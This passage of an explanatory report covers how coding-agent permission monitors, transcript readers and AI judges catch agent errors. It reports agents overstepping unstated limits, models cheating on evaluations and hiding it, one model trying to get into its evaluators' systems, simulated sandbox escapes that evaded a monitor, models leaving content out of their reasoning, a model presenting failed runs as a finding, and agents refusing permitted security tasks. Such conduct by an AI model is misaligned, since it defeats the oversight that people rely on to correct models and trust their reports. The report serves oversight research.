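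Under Anthropic's current rules for the monitor, a general request does not count as consent. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. An approval normally covers one action. A limit such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it, even if the agent judges that it no longer applies. But the monitor rereads these limits from the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. A user who needs a guarantee has to write a permanent rule in the settings.

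Strict rules don't help if the user never mentioned the limit. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and two other coding agents on tasks with deliberately vague instructions. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a series of experiments but doesn't say to delete only the user's own. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the monitor approves. Claude Code's monitor let through 13 of 24 actions that crossed an unstated limit like this one and blocked 19 of 52 legitimate actions, so it told the two apart little better than chance. The other two products let through 80% and 93% of the actions that crossed a limit.

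Across all three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. No monitor, however intelligent, could have detected these violations, and neither could a colleague watching the user's screen. The user would have recognized them immediately if they had read the approval prompt and it had shown whose files were affected.

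When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating what the agent could touch, the miss rate of Claude Code's monitor on the same actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. The starting figures are higher than before because the monitor gave different verdicts when it judged the same actions again. In 384 new runs with the extra sentence, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. However, the sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, whereas a real user would have to think of every restriction that matters.

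Even with clear rules, a monitor needs to know what a command affects. Yang and colleagues compared nine models using the same procedure and found that monitors missed 60% of wrongly cancelled jobs when they couldn't see the results of earlier commands, and 4% when they could. Anthropic hides those results to protect its monitor from planted instructions, but this also makes it harder for the monitor to tell what a command affects.

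The monitor's miss rate therefore depends heavily on the test:

| Test of Claude Code's monitor | Harmful actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real oversteps | 17% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic with the firm Apollo Research, 2026 | Artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% |
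| Yang and colleagues, limits unstated | 24 out-of-scope actions | 42% to 67% over three rounds |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | The same 24 actions | 8% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the versions of the monitor differ. Still, the monitor does best when an action is dangerous in itself or the limits are explicit, and worst when only the user knows the limits. This may also be why people have more to contribute when reviewing a plan than a command.

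Getting people to state their limits in advance could be difficult. A third group in Yan's experiment could set rules beforehand on whether actions such as spending money or deleting files were always allowed, never allowed or allowed only if the assistant asked first. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were asked about.

### Which approvals people keep

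Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The monitor is designed to block some actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outsider, even if the user consents. The user then has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents for often making users choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer they can barely control. Claude Code now lets users keep the reviewer and add rules that still require a prompt for particular commands. These rules match a command's text, so they can miss the same action written differently.

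*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how people at three of Anthropic's customers limit their use of auto mode. An engineer at the software company Gusto turns it off when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action himself. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at the health company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails and chat messages to other people. Two of these three exceptions concern what other people will read under the user's name, rather than dangerous commands. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may not be typical.

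## Reading the records of what agents did

Someone who reads a transcript sees an agent's whole run after it has ended. By then it is too late to stop any action, but it is easier to see how the actions fit together than when approving each command before it runs. Many transcript readers are evaluators, who test what agents can do by giving them standard sets of tasks called benchmarks. Most tasks end in a simple score, such as pass or fail, and evaluators read transcripts because the same score can have very different causes.

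An agent may fail a task because of a fault in the equipment. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave several models chemistry questions that required looking up values with software tools. One model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 52%, but many of its runs had ended when the server failed to process a tool request. In the runs without this fault, the model scored 97%.

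A passing result can also be misleading. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, describe a task from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The agent was supposed to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the final graph. It passed by reading the labels in the script that draws the graph, without running any of the three.

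The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, looked for cheating in its tests of AI agents' hacking skill. It counts any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined attempted to cheat some of the time. In one test, which a setup mistake had made impossible to solve, a model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems and set off a security alert.

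AISI's staff review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation the institute publishes. This gets harder as tasks grow. Mohl and colleagues note that a single task can take 100 million to a billion tokens (words or parts of words). Reading even 100 million would take one person roughly 5,000 hours, so evaluators now give much of the reading to AI judges.

### What readers look for

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at AISI, the evaluation organisation METR and several other bodies, gives the fullest account of how practitioners read transcripts. It recommends reading some transcripts in full and only parts of the rest, such as the start and end, or the five turns on either side of an interesting moment. It also lists signs that a transcript deserves a closer look. These signs are cues like those that fire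 commanders and nurses use, and some are much easier to write down than others.

| Cue | What it may mean | What a program would need to use it |
|---|---|---|
| "Command not found" or a similar error | A tool is missing | A text search |
| The run stopped at a length limit | A broken tool or a badly designed task | A count, then a reader to find the cause |
| Success in suspiciously few steps | The agent found a shortcut | Knowledge of how long an honest solution takes |
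| A hard task solved while easier ones failed | A shortcut in the hard task, or a fault in the easy ones | Difficulty ratings from another source |
| Wandering off the task without refusing it | A disguised refusal | A definition with examples |
| Signs that the agent suspects a test | The agent may be behaving differently from usual | A search for words such as "scenario" finds some cases; the best method is an open question |

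(The guide does not explain the cue about hard and easy tasks, so its meaning here is an interpretation.)

A program can easily count steps, but how many steps are "suspiciously few" depends on the task. Ten might be quick for one problem and slow for another, and a reader who has solved the problem or read fifty attempts at it will know which. The plastics factory commander had the same kind of knowledge when he expected the smoke to turn white within a minute. Dubois and colleagues suggest giving an AI judge the intended solution, which would give it part of this knowledge.

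They also show how to automate a check for something a reader noticed. They ran 40 cybersecurity challenges ten times each, and the scores were lower than they expected. When they read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found agents that had declined to take key steps, often calling them too dangerous, or had stopped halfway. Searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few of these refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. The researchers then wrote instructions for an AI judge that defined four categories, ranging from no refusal to persistent refusal.

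The judge categorised 99% of 400 validation transcripts correctly, but while checking them the researchers found agents that had given up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable, so they widened their definition of an indirect refusal. The 99% is probably close to the best that AI judges can do, since refusals are fairly easy to recognise and a single researcher supplied the right answers. The judge also did only the last part of the work, in an inquiry that began because people who knew the models were surprised by a low score.

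Any list of cues may still be incomplete. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests, a folder name in the error messages revealed that it was a test, which researchers noticed only later. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of the field's knowledge comes from informal experiments and anecdotes. The surgeons who described their operations from memory left out most of their decisions, and expert transcript readers may well do the same.

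Transcript reading would suit the critical decision method unusually well because a transcript, unlike a fire, still exists at the time of the interview. An interviewer could go through the transcript message by message with someone who caught a problem that colleagues had missed.

### Testing AI judges against human readers

Mohl and colleagues built AI judges to find four flaws that make benchmark scores misleading. The agent may have access to the answer, the agent may be able to pass by guessing, a tool may not work, or the instructions may not specify the form of the answer, as when "light blue" is marked wrong because the official answer is "blue".

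Five people graded transcripts on a scale from 0 (no evidence of the flaw) to 3 (a flaw that affected the result), and the AI judges used the same scale. Each flaw had two judges with identical instructions, one running on GPT-5.4 and one on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers adjusted the instructions on one set of transcripts, froze them, and tested the judges on another set.

Because real flaws are rare, the researchers oversampled flagged transcripts for the human graders, then weighted the results to correct for this. The rates below count a grade of 2 or 3 as a flag. The version of kappa used is for graded scales and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

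| Flaw | Model behind the judge | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | GPT-5.4 | 30% | 16% | 0.40 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 5% | 0.57 |
| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 75% | 3% | 0.74 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 11% | 0.49 |
| Open to guessing | GPT-5.4 | 7% | 14% | 0.75 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 6% | 0.65 |
| Broken tool | GPT-5.4 | 26% | 11% | 0.33 |
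| | Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 8% | 0.15 |

The Sonnet judge for broken tools could barely distinguish real failures from harmless ones. It caught two of the ten failures that the graders confirmed. Ten is a small sample, but even at the optimistic end of the estimate, the judge missed more than half of the real failures. The GPT-5.4 judge caught nine of the ten, but about five in six of its flags were wrong.

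Broken tools are hard to identify because commands routinely fail in ordinary transcripts. To decide whether a failure is the benchmark's fault, a reader has to know what its designers intended. CORE-Bench, for example, deliberately makes agents install their own software. The Sonnet judge treated the missing software as intended, but the GPT-5.4 judge often reported it as a fault. The two judges agreed on broken tools only slightly more than chance would produce (kappa = 0.18). GPT-5.4 also wrongly flagged ordinary exchanges in a customer service benchmark as leaked answers, while Sonnet did not.

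A judge with a good kappa can also have a high miss rate. The GPT-5.4 judge for unclear formats had a kappa of 0.74 but missed three-quarters of the real cases. It caught 14 of the 20 real cases in the sample that people graded, but the six it missed came disproportionately from groups in which people had checked only a small share of the transcripts, so each miss represents many more.

A weak judge can still be useful if it reads enough transcripts and a person checks every flag. Suppose a share *p* of transcripts contains a flaw and the judge catches a share *c* of those. The chance of finding no flaws at all in *n* transcripts is:

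(1 − *p* × *c*)ⁿ

Mohl and colleagues ask how many transcripts must be checked, with no flaws found, before an evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are flawed. They assume that a person catches 80% of flaws and an AI judge 50%, which gives about 75 transcripts for the person and 120 for the judge. The Sonnet judge caught 17% of flaws involving broken tools, and at that rate it would need to check about 350, which is still feasible for a machine. However, the formula assumes that misses are random, and checking more transcripts won't help if a judge always overlooks the same kind of flaw.

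### Seeing the label first

The human grades in this test also have a weakness, because people could see the AI judges' conclusions while grading the test set. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people grade without seeing them, because people's judgments tend to drift toward an answer they have already seen, an effect called anchoring.

The study contains a hint of how much this may matter. People graded the first set of transcripts without seeing any output from the judges, and the researchers then tuned the judges on those grades. That should have made agreement higher on the first set, but it was higher on the test set for seven of the eight judges. For unclear formats, the kappa of the GPT-5.4 judge rose from 0.19 to 0.74. Anchoring would explain this, but so might the different benchmarks or the larger share of flagged transcripts in the test sample.

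Adeniji and colleagues are more explicit about the problem. In another part of their study, agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that gave a wrong result 15% of the time. Simple rule-based programs, called detectors, labelled each transcript on questions such as whether the final answer was correct and whether the agent had checked the calculator's work. One of the researchers reviewed 90 transcripts with these labels visible, and for 67 confirmed every label in one step instead of answering each question separately.

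The reviewer agreed with the detector for checking on 67 of the 81 transcripts where a comparison was possible, or 82.7%. This sounds respectable, but kappa was only 0.29. The published totals are enough to reconstruct the full comparison:

| | Reviewer: agent checked | Reviewer: agent did not check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: agent checked | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Detector: agent did not check | 2 | 63 | 65 |
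| Total | 6 | 75 | 81 |

Kappa is low because checking was rare. The detector reported a check in 16 of 81 transcripts and the reviewer in six. If both had distributed their verdicts at random, this is how often they would still have agreed:

- Both say the agent checked: 16/81 × 6/81 = 1.5%
- Both say it did not: 65/81 × 75/81 = 74.3%

Chance agreement is therefore 75.8%, and kappa is (82.7 − 75.8) / (100 − 75.8), or about 0.29. A detector that never reported a check would have agreed with the reviewer on 75 of the 81 transcripts, or 93%. Its raw agreement would have been higher than the real detector's, but it would have been useless for finding checks, and its kappa would have been zero.

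Suppose checking had been common, with both seeing a check in 33 transcripts, neither seeing one in 34, and the same 14 disagreements. Raw agreement would still be 82.7%, but chance agreement would fall to 49% and kappa would rise to 0.66.

In this study, the reviewer made 67 one-step confirmations and agreed with the detector about checking in 67 transcripts. If these are the same transcripts, the reviewer disagreed with the detector every time they considered the question separately. That could be a sign of anchoring, or the reviewer may have opened the separate questions only to correct obviously wrong labels.

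Adeniji and colleagues also had two people label 40 randomly chosen transcripts without seeing any other labels, which removed anchoring. On whether the agent had checked its work, their kappas with the detector were 0.28 and −0.18 (a negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce). Their kappa with each other was 0.29, so the question was hard to answer even without anchoring.

### What "ground truth" means

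Researchers test a judge against answers they call the "ground truth". The phrase is accurate for some questions. Everyone in Adeniji and colleagues' study agreed on whether the final answers were correct, because arithmetic settles it. The researchers also knew exactly when the calculator was wrong, because they had introduced its errors themselves.

It is less clear whether an agent "checked" a result. In one transcript, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent carried on with 6 without comment. The detector recorded no check because it looked only for repeated calculations. For the same reason, it counted agents stuck in a loop as checking. In two other transcripts, the agent said a result was wrong and explained why but did not recalculate. The reviewer counted this as a check, but the detector did not.

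People agree much more often on what an agent did than on how to label it. The two independent annotators agreed in 32 of 35 cases on which number the agent went on to use, but in only 24 of 42 (kappa 0.17) on whether it had replaced a wrong number without saying so. An evaluator would probably get more reliable answers by asking separately whether the agent repeated the calculation and whether it said anything was wrong.

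Human reviewers sometimes depart from the instructions. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, used AI judges to find coding agents that overstepped. One judge looked for agents that changed files when the user had only asked a question. A person who could not see the judge's verdicts reviewed ten of these transcripts and agreed with it on seven, a kappa of 0.44. In the other three, the agent had changed only comments or documentation, which the reviewer did not count although the rubric covered any change to a file.

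Lim and Neo conclude that the reviewer misread the rubric and the judge was right, which is correct by the letter of the rubric. If they had treated the human labels as the truth, they would have estimated that 45% of the judge's flags were wrong. The judge's behaviour is the same either way, but the result depends on whether rewriting a comment counts as overstepping. The reviewer may have noticed that users care less about comments than about working code, which is a reason to reconsider the rubric. Lim and Neo point out that revising it would change what they are measuring and require a new test.

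Graders can agree on a score without resolving such questions. In one security benchmark that Mohl and colleagues examined, an agent used a secret key it had apparently memorised in training. Both judges and the human grader scored the case 1, for a potential flaw, because none of them could tell whether this was a leak or a fair use of public knowledge.

Agreement can rise when raters look at less evidence. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had two AI models label failures in chatbot conversations. The models' kappa was 0.62 when they read the conversations and 0.84 when they read only a shared summary of signals that they and a third model had tagged. Potts and Sudhof chose the summaries to get consistent labels for studying broad patterns. But any mistakes in a shared summary will affect both raters, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the labels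 are more accurate.

They used AI annotators because thoroughly reviewing one conversation could take a person extensive research and was often feasible only with AI help. Users' reactions would have been a poor substitute, because in 79% of the failures the AI annotator identified among 100,000 conversations, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

AISI estimated its cheating monitor's miss rate from examples that people had identified by hand. This estimate would leave out any cheating that both people and the monitor overlooked, so AISI treats its cheating rates as minimums.

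Planting problems avoids this difficulty but is hard to do. Mohl and colleagues gave agents the official solution to see whether the judges would notice them using it, but the agents often ignored it and worked honestly, sometimes failing the task. Researchers who plant an opportunity to cheat therefore still have to read the transcript to find out whether the agent took it.

### When there is less to read

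Transcripts often include the reasoning an agent wrote before acting, which can show whether it misunderstood a rule or knowingly broke it. In AISI's cheating study, however, models often wrote nothing about the step that counted as cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for those steps. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

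AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, AISI published a report on how monitorability might decline, which drew on 25 expert interviews (*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). AISI has since measured the decline in its tests of unreleased models, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

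凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes AISI's measurements of how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was a problem that would take a strong competition student about six minutes, compared with about 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

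When a model writes down less of its reasoning, human readers and AI judges lose the same evidence, because both work from the same transcript. An AI judge can read more transcripts than a person, but that doesn't recover reasoning the model never wrote. Both still have the record of the agent's actions, and AISI tested how much an AI monitor could detect from actions alone. Researchers told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the most weakly protected version, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

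The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Actions therefore remain good evidence when an agent needs many steps to reach its goal, but are much weaker evidence when it needs only a few.

Readers can still use several of the cues in Dubois and colleagues' guide without written reasoning, such as error messages, step counts and differences between results on hard and easy tasks. But success in very few steps is becoming harder to interpret. When models had to write out their working, a correct answer with no working was a good reason to suspect a shortcut. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything down will produce the same short transcript even when it takes no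 shortcut.

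## Grading open-ended work

A grader judges whether an agent's result is any good, while a transcript reader looks at how the agent reached it. Grading is hard when the task has no single right answer. For example, a research report can be accurate throughout but make its main finding hard to spot, and two experts may disagree about how much that matters.

The simplest method is to have a person compare two pieces of work and say which is better. The Remote Labor Index, a test of how well AI agents do real freelance jobs, uses a version of this. As the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains, evaluators might compare an agent's animated advertisement with one that a paid professional made from the same brief. The agent succeeds if its advertisement is at least as good. Nobody has to write down what makes a good advertisement, but every task needs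 a professional's version, and a developer can't learn what to fix from the verdict alone.

A rubric breaks the judgment into criteria that a grader can check one at a time, and these usually come from people who know the job. Khan, Richards and colleagues (2025) doubled one rubric-based benchmark, APEX-v1, to 400 cases covering the work of investment bankers, management consultants, lawyers at large firms and family doctors. An AI judge can apply the criteria in place of a person, but whether that works depends on how much of the expert's judgment the rubric captures.

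### From a judgment to a rubric

In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how they wrote and tested their criteria. Their benchmark puts an AI agent in a simulated company for a working day, where another model plays its colleagues. The 100 tasks contain 566 checks, each covering one thing the agent must do or must not do.

In one task, the agent plays a television programming director, and a network broadcast has pushed an advertiser's show off the schedule. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent in the study, updated the listings and kept its colleagues informed. But in two of its three runs, it offered the advertiser airtime before the sales manager had agreed.

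Suppose an experienced sales manager reads that email and winces. Turning her reaction into part of a rubric takes several steps, and some of her judgment can leak away at each:

1. She notices that something is wrong. If she doesn't notice, or the point is too obvious to her to mention, it never reaches the rubric. The surgeons who taught from memory left out most of their decisions this way.
2. She gives a reason: nobody had approved the offer. People sometimes give a plausible reason instead of the real one. She may actually have been annoyed by the email's tone.
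3. Someone turns the reason into a rule, such as "Do not offer a replacement slot before the sales manager agrees in writing." She would know when to make an exception, but the rule may not include it.
4. The rule joins a list of others, and a formula combines them into a score. She would have rejected the whole day's work over this one email, but in an average it may cost only a few points.
5. A grader who has never met her applies the rule to new work, and has to decide whether "we might have something at 9:30" counts as an offer.

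Barres and colleagues guard against several of these leaks. Each check states the required facts, explains why the behaviour matters and lists what a grader should accept and reject. It must also cite where in the simulated company the agent could have learned what people expected. An agent passes a run only if it passes every check, so an unauthorised offer fails the run even if the rest of the work is good.

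They also tested the checks before using them. For each task they wrote one workday done right, which had to pass every check, and about seven with deliberate mistakes, which had to fail the relevant checks. In these tests, 92.8% of the checks caught at least one deliberate mistake. The other 40 or so caught none, though they might still work.

Other people then looked for unfair checks. The researchers had already spent at least two weeks revising the most promising tasks, but in 61 of 562 ratings, a separate quality-control team still did not rate the check as fair. Professionals also did some of the workdays themselves. Of the 286 checks they missed and gave an explanation for, they thought they would have met, or probably would have met, 204 in their own jobs. The other 82 may include requirements that not every workplace shares.

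### Criteria that change during grading

An expert may not have a complete standard in mind before grading, although the five steps make it look that way. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied developers who were setting up AI judges. The developers needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading the outputs led them to change the criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They point out that teachers also update a marking scheme when they see which mistakes students commonly make.

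Because of drift, a grader may have marked the first outputs by a different standard from the last. The obvious remedy is to regrade the early ones. Shankar and colleagues consider whether their participants would have settled on fixed criteria with another hour or two of grading. Even if they had, a new model could start the drift again, because the criteria depended partly on the outputs they had seen.

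The Remote Labor Index has since shown how a new model can affect a fixed standard. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the agent's work and the professional's in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the agent's version. The Center tuned the judge's threshold on four earlier models until the judge accepted about the same share of projects as human evaluators did, then used the same judge on two newer models.

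| Whose work | Share people accepted | Share the AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge accepted every GPT-5.5 project that people accepted, about two-thirds of its acceptances would still have been mistakes. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress, but nobody could use it to decide whether a particular project was ready for a client.

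The Center for AI Safety attributes the errors to the judge's trouble with professional software. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model. A grader has to open the 3D model to discover that the picture doesn't come from it. The judge's threshold was set on weaker work, which probably also contributed to the errors. If most of the earlier failures were easy to see, the tuning included little work that only looked professional.

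Criteria written for one generation of models need retesting on the next, with people grading at least a sample. If the criteria change, the old scores can't be compared with the new ones unless someone regrades the old work under the new criteria.

### Epoch AI grades by hand

Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. In an early version of this test, in February 2026, the only grader was a researcher who tried to automate his own job. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, he counted a task as completed only if he would want to use the product in practice. The models failed every task. His standard was realistic, but nobody else could have applied it.

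The next round, in October, used rubrics. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders judged the models' work by the criteria they would apply to an employee's, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

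One of the experiments shows that work can meet many criteria and still be unusable. While testing other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This work might well earn points on a rubric for running the experiment, analysing the data and stating a clear conclusion. A colleague who knew how such tests go wrong would have seen that the conclusion was worthless.

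In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee on any task. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor when analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

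A likely reason for the gap is that benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, as Hong and colleagues note. Two models can do equally well on those tasks and still differ on other work. But 17 points is less conclusive if the November round was about as small as October's. With 11 tasks, one task going from complete failure to full marks moves the average by nine points. Epoch's staff also graded by Epoch's own taste, and another organisation might have preferred different charts.

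### Models that like their own work

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. In the same tests, they tended to stay with their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. These problems probably have a common cause. A model that doesn't detect clutter will draw a cluttered chart and then miss the clutter when it reviews the chart. The model may also recognise its own style and rate it higher.

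The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is favouritism, a different model should be a fairer judge. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, and got better results by adding a separate critic agent that reviewed each piece as a demanding client would. But if models share a blind spot, changing the judge won't help much. In the television task, Claude Fable 5.2 graded GPT-6.2 Astra's workday and approved of the unauthorised offer because "the slot is hers to schedule". Favouritism doesn't explain why Claude approved of a competitor's work, so it seems to have misunderstood the job in the same way.

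### An AI judge with a good rubric

An AI judge can do very well once people have written the criteria. CoworkerBench uses DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive model, to decide whether an agent passed each check. The judge has to quote evidence from the record, and a program confirms that each quotation appears there. Barres and colleagues had people grade 953 of the same check results without seeing the judge's verdicts.

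| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with the AI judge | 93.1% | 0.71 |
| One reviewer with another reviewer | 90.4% | 0.61 |
| The AI judge with the reviewers' consensus after discussion | 97.8% | not given |

The judge agreed with individual reviewers slightly more often than the reviewers agreed with each other. Occasional slips by the reviewers could explain this. If each reviewer independently differs from the eventual consensus on 5% of checks, two reviewers will disagree on nearly 10%, which matches the observed rate. The judge differed from the consensus on 2.2% of checks, so it should disagree with a single reviewer on about 7%, which also matches. On this interpretation, the judge was more reliable than either reviewer working alone.

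The disputed checks point the same way. The reviewers initially disagreed on roughly 90 of the 953, and the judge ended up on the wrong side of the consensus about 20 times. Even if all 20 were among the disputed checks, the judge had already given the eventual answer in about three-quarters of the disputes. (If the reviewers learned the judge's verdict before their discussion, it could have influenced them, and these figures would flatter the judge.)

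The judge's errors were systematic, however. People reviewed 150 complete runs and agreed with its overall verdict on 142. The judge passed the other eight, which the people failed. Agreement was also lower on checks about keeping confidences (81.7%) than on other checks (93.6%). Checks about confidences often depend on hints. An agent may refuse to share a secret but reveal it through the wording of the refusal, and readers can reasonably disagree about whether it has.

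Automated grading did less well in OpenAI's GDPval, another test of professional work, which the Center for AI Safety cites. The automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. The results may differ because the graders faced different kinds of question. A grader comparing two reports has to decide what matters, whereas checking whether an email went out before an approval is mostly a matter of fact once someone has decided that the order matters.

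### The same work without the rubric

Barres and colleagues tested this by removing the checks. Five leading models each read 446 runs three times and answered only whether the agent had handled the workday well. Four of the five missed 62% to 78% of the runs that had failed the checks, taking the judge's verdicts with the checks as correct.

The researchers then looked at what these models had written about the failed checks in runs they approved:

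- In 47% of cases, the model never mentioned the problem.
- In 39%, it described exactly what the agent had done and called it right.
- In 14%, it named the problem but let it go.

The models reviewed the two workdays with the unauthorised airtime offer a total of 30 times and approved them every time. In 19 of those reviews, they described the offer and endorsed it. More careful reading might fix cases where the models miss a problem, but cases where they notice it and approve anyway need a different standard.

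People given only the question would also miss things, so the comparison would be more convincing if it included their miss rate. Barres and colleagues also work for Mercor, which supplies expert human labour for training and testing AI and so benefits if AI judges need standards written by people. But these concerns don't easily account for the two results together. A cheap model graded about as well as a person when it used the checks, which contained expert judgment supplied by people. Most of the leading models approved the majority of the failures when they didn't have the checks.

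More capable models may eventually close part of this gap. Across 15 models, performance on most checks closely followed general capability, with a correlation of 0.87, but for keeping confidences the correlation was only 0.30 and not statistically significant. That result rests on just 36 checks and measures how agents behave rather than how they grade. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will judge discretion better.

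### High agreement can hide missed errors

Two studies of simpler tasks show that a judge can easily seem reliable by accepting nearly everything. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty computer programs and then judged each other's feedback. Most recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the wrong feedback. Current models may do better than these 2025 models, but the CoworkerBench judges were also lenient.

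*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) looks at a test in which a model has to choose the grammatical sentence in each pair. Some pairs are faulty because human judges don't support the official answer. AI validators agreed with the majority of human judges on about 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But the AI validators found only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person found 47%. These misses barely lowered the agreement because only 5.5% of pairs were faulty.

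The AI validators did better on a French version of the test, where they found 38% to 46% of the faulty pairs, so the weakness varies with the material. Anyone choosing an AI judge should first check how many bad items it rejects, and then how often it agrees with people.

### Sharing the grading between people and AI

If people and AI judges make different mistakes, combining them could work better than using either alone. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed two ways to do this. In one, an AI assistant helps a person judge. In the other, people and AI systems both act as raters, and the final grade comes from whichever is likely to be more reliable for that case.

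Invented figures can illustrate the second form. Suppose an AI judge is right on 95% of 800 easy cases and 60% of 200 hard ones, while a person is right on 85% of both. The judge alone gets 88% right, and the person alone gets 85%. If the person takes the hard cases and the judge takes the easy ones, together they get 93% right. But if nobody can tell which cases are hard, and the person takes a random 200, together they get 87.4%, slightly worse than the judge alone.

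The benefit therefore depends on predicting when the judge will be wrong. Judges that can flag uncertain cases could pass them to a person. In CoworkerBench, though, the models without a rubric rarely expressed doubt about the problems they let through. They named and excused 14% of these problems, and only those would give a person an obvious reason to look again.

Sending a case to a person whenever two AI judges disagree may not help much either. When Barres and colleagues compared their judge with one from another model family, the two gave the same verdict on 178 of 180 readings of complete runs. If the main judge made mistakes as often on these readings as on the runs that people reviewed, about ten of its verdicts were wrong, and reviewing the two disagreements would have caught at most two of them.

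In the other form, AI helps a person to judge, but the person may still trust a wrong answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested simple procedures for helping people check a model's answers. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. The procedures gave no overall advantage, although in one of the two studies, showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong. In the main experiment, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were incorrect, possibly because they had looked for evidence that supported them.

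Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier research in which simple procedures had seemed to work. They concluded that the participants probably succeeded partly because they had knowledge that the models lacked. That advantage shrinks as models gain knowledge, so a procedure that worked with an older model may add nothing with a newer one.

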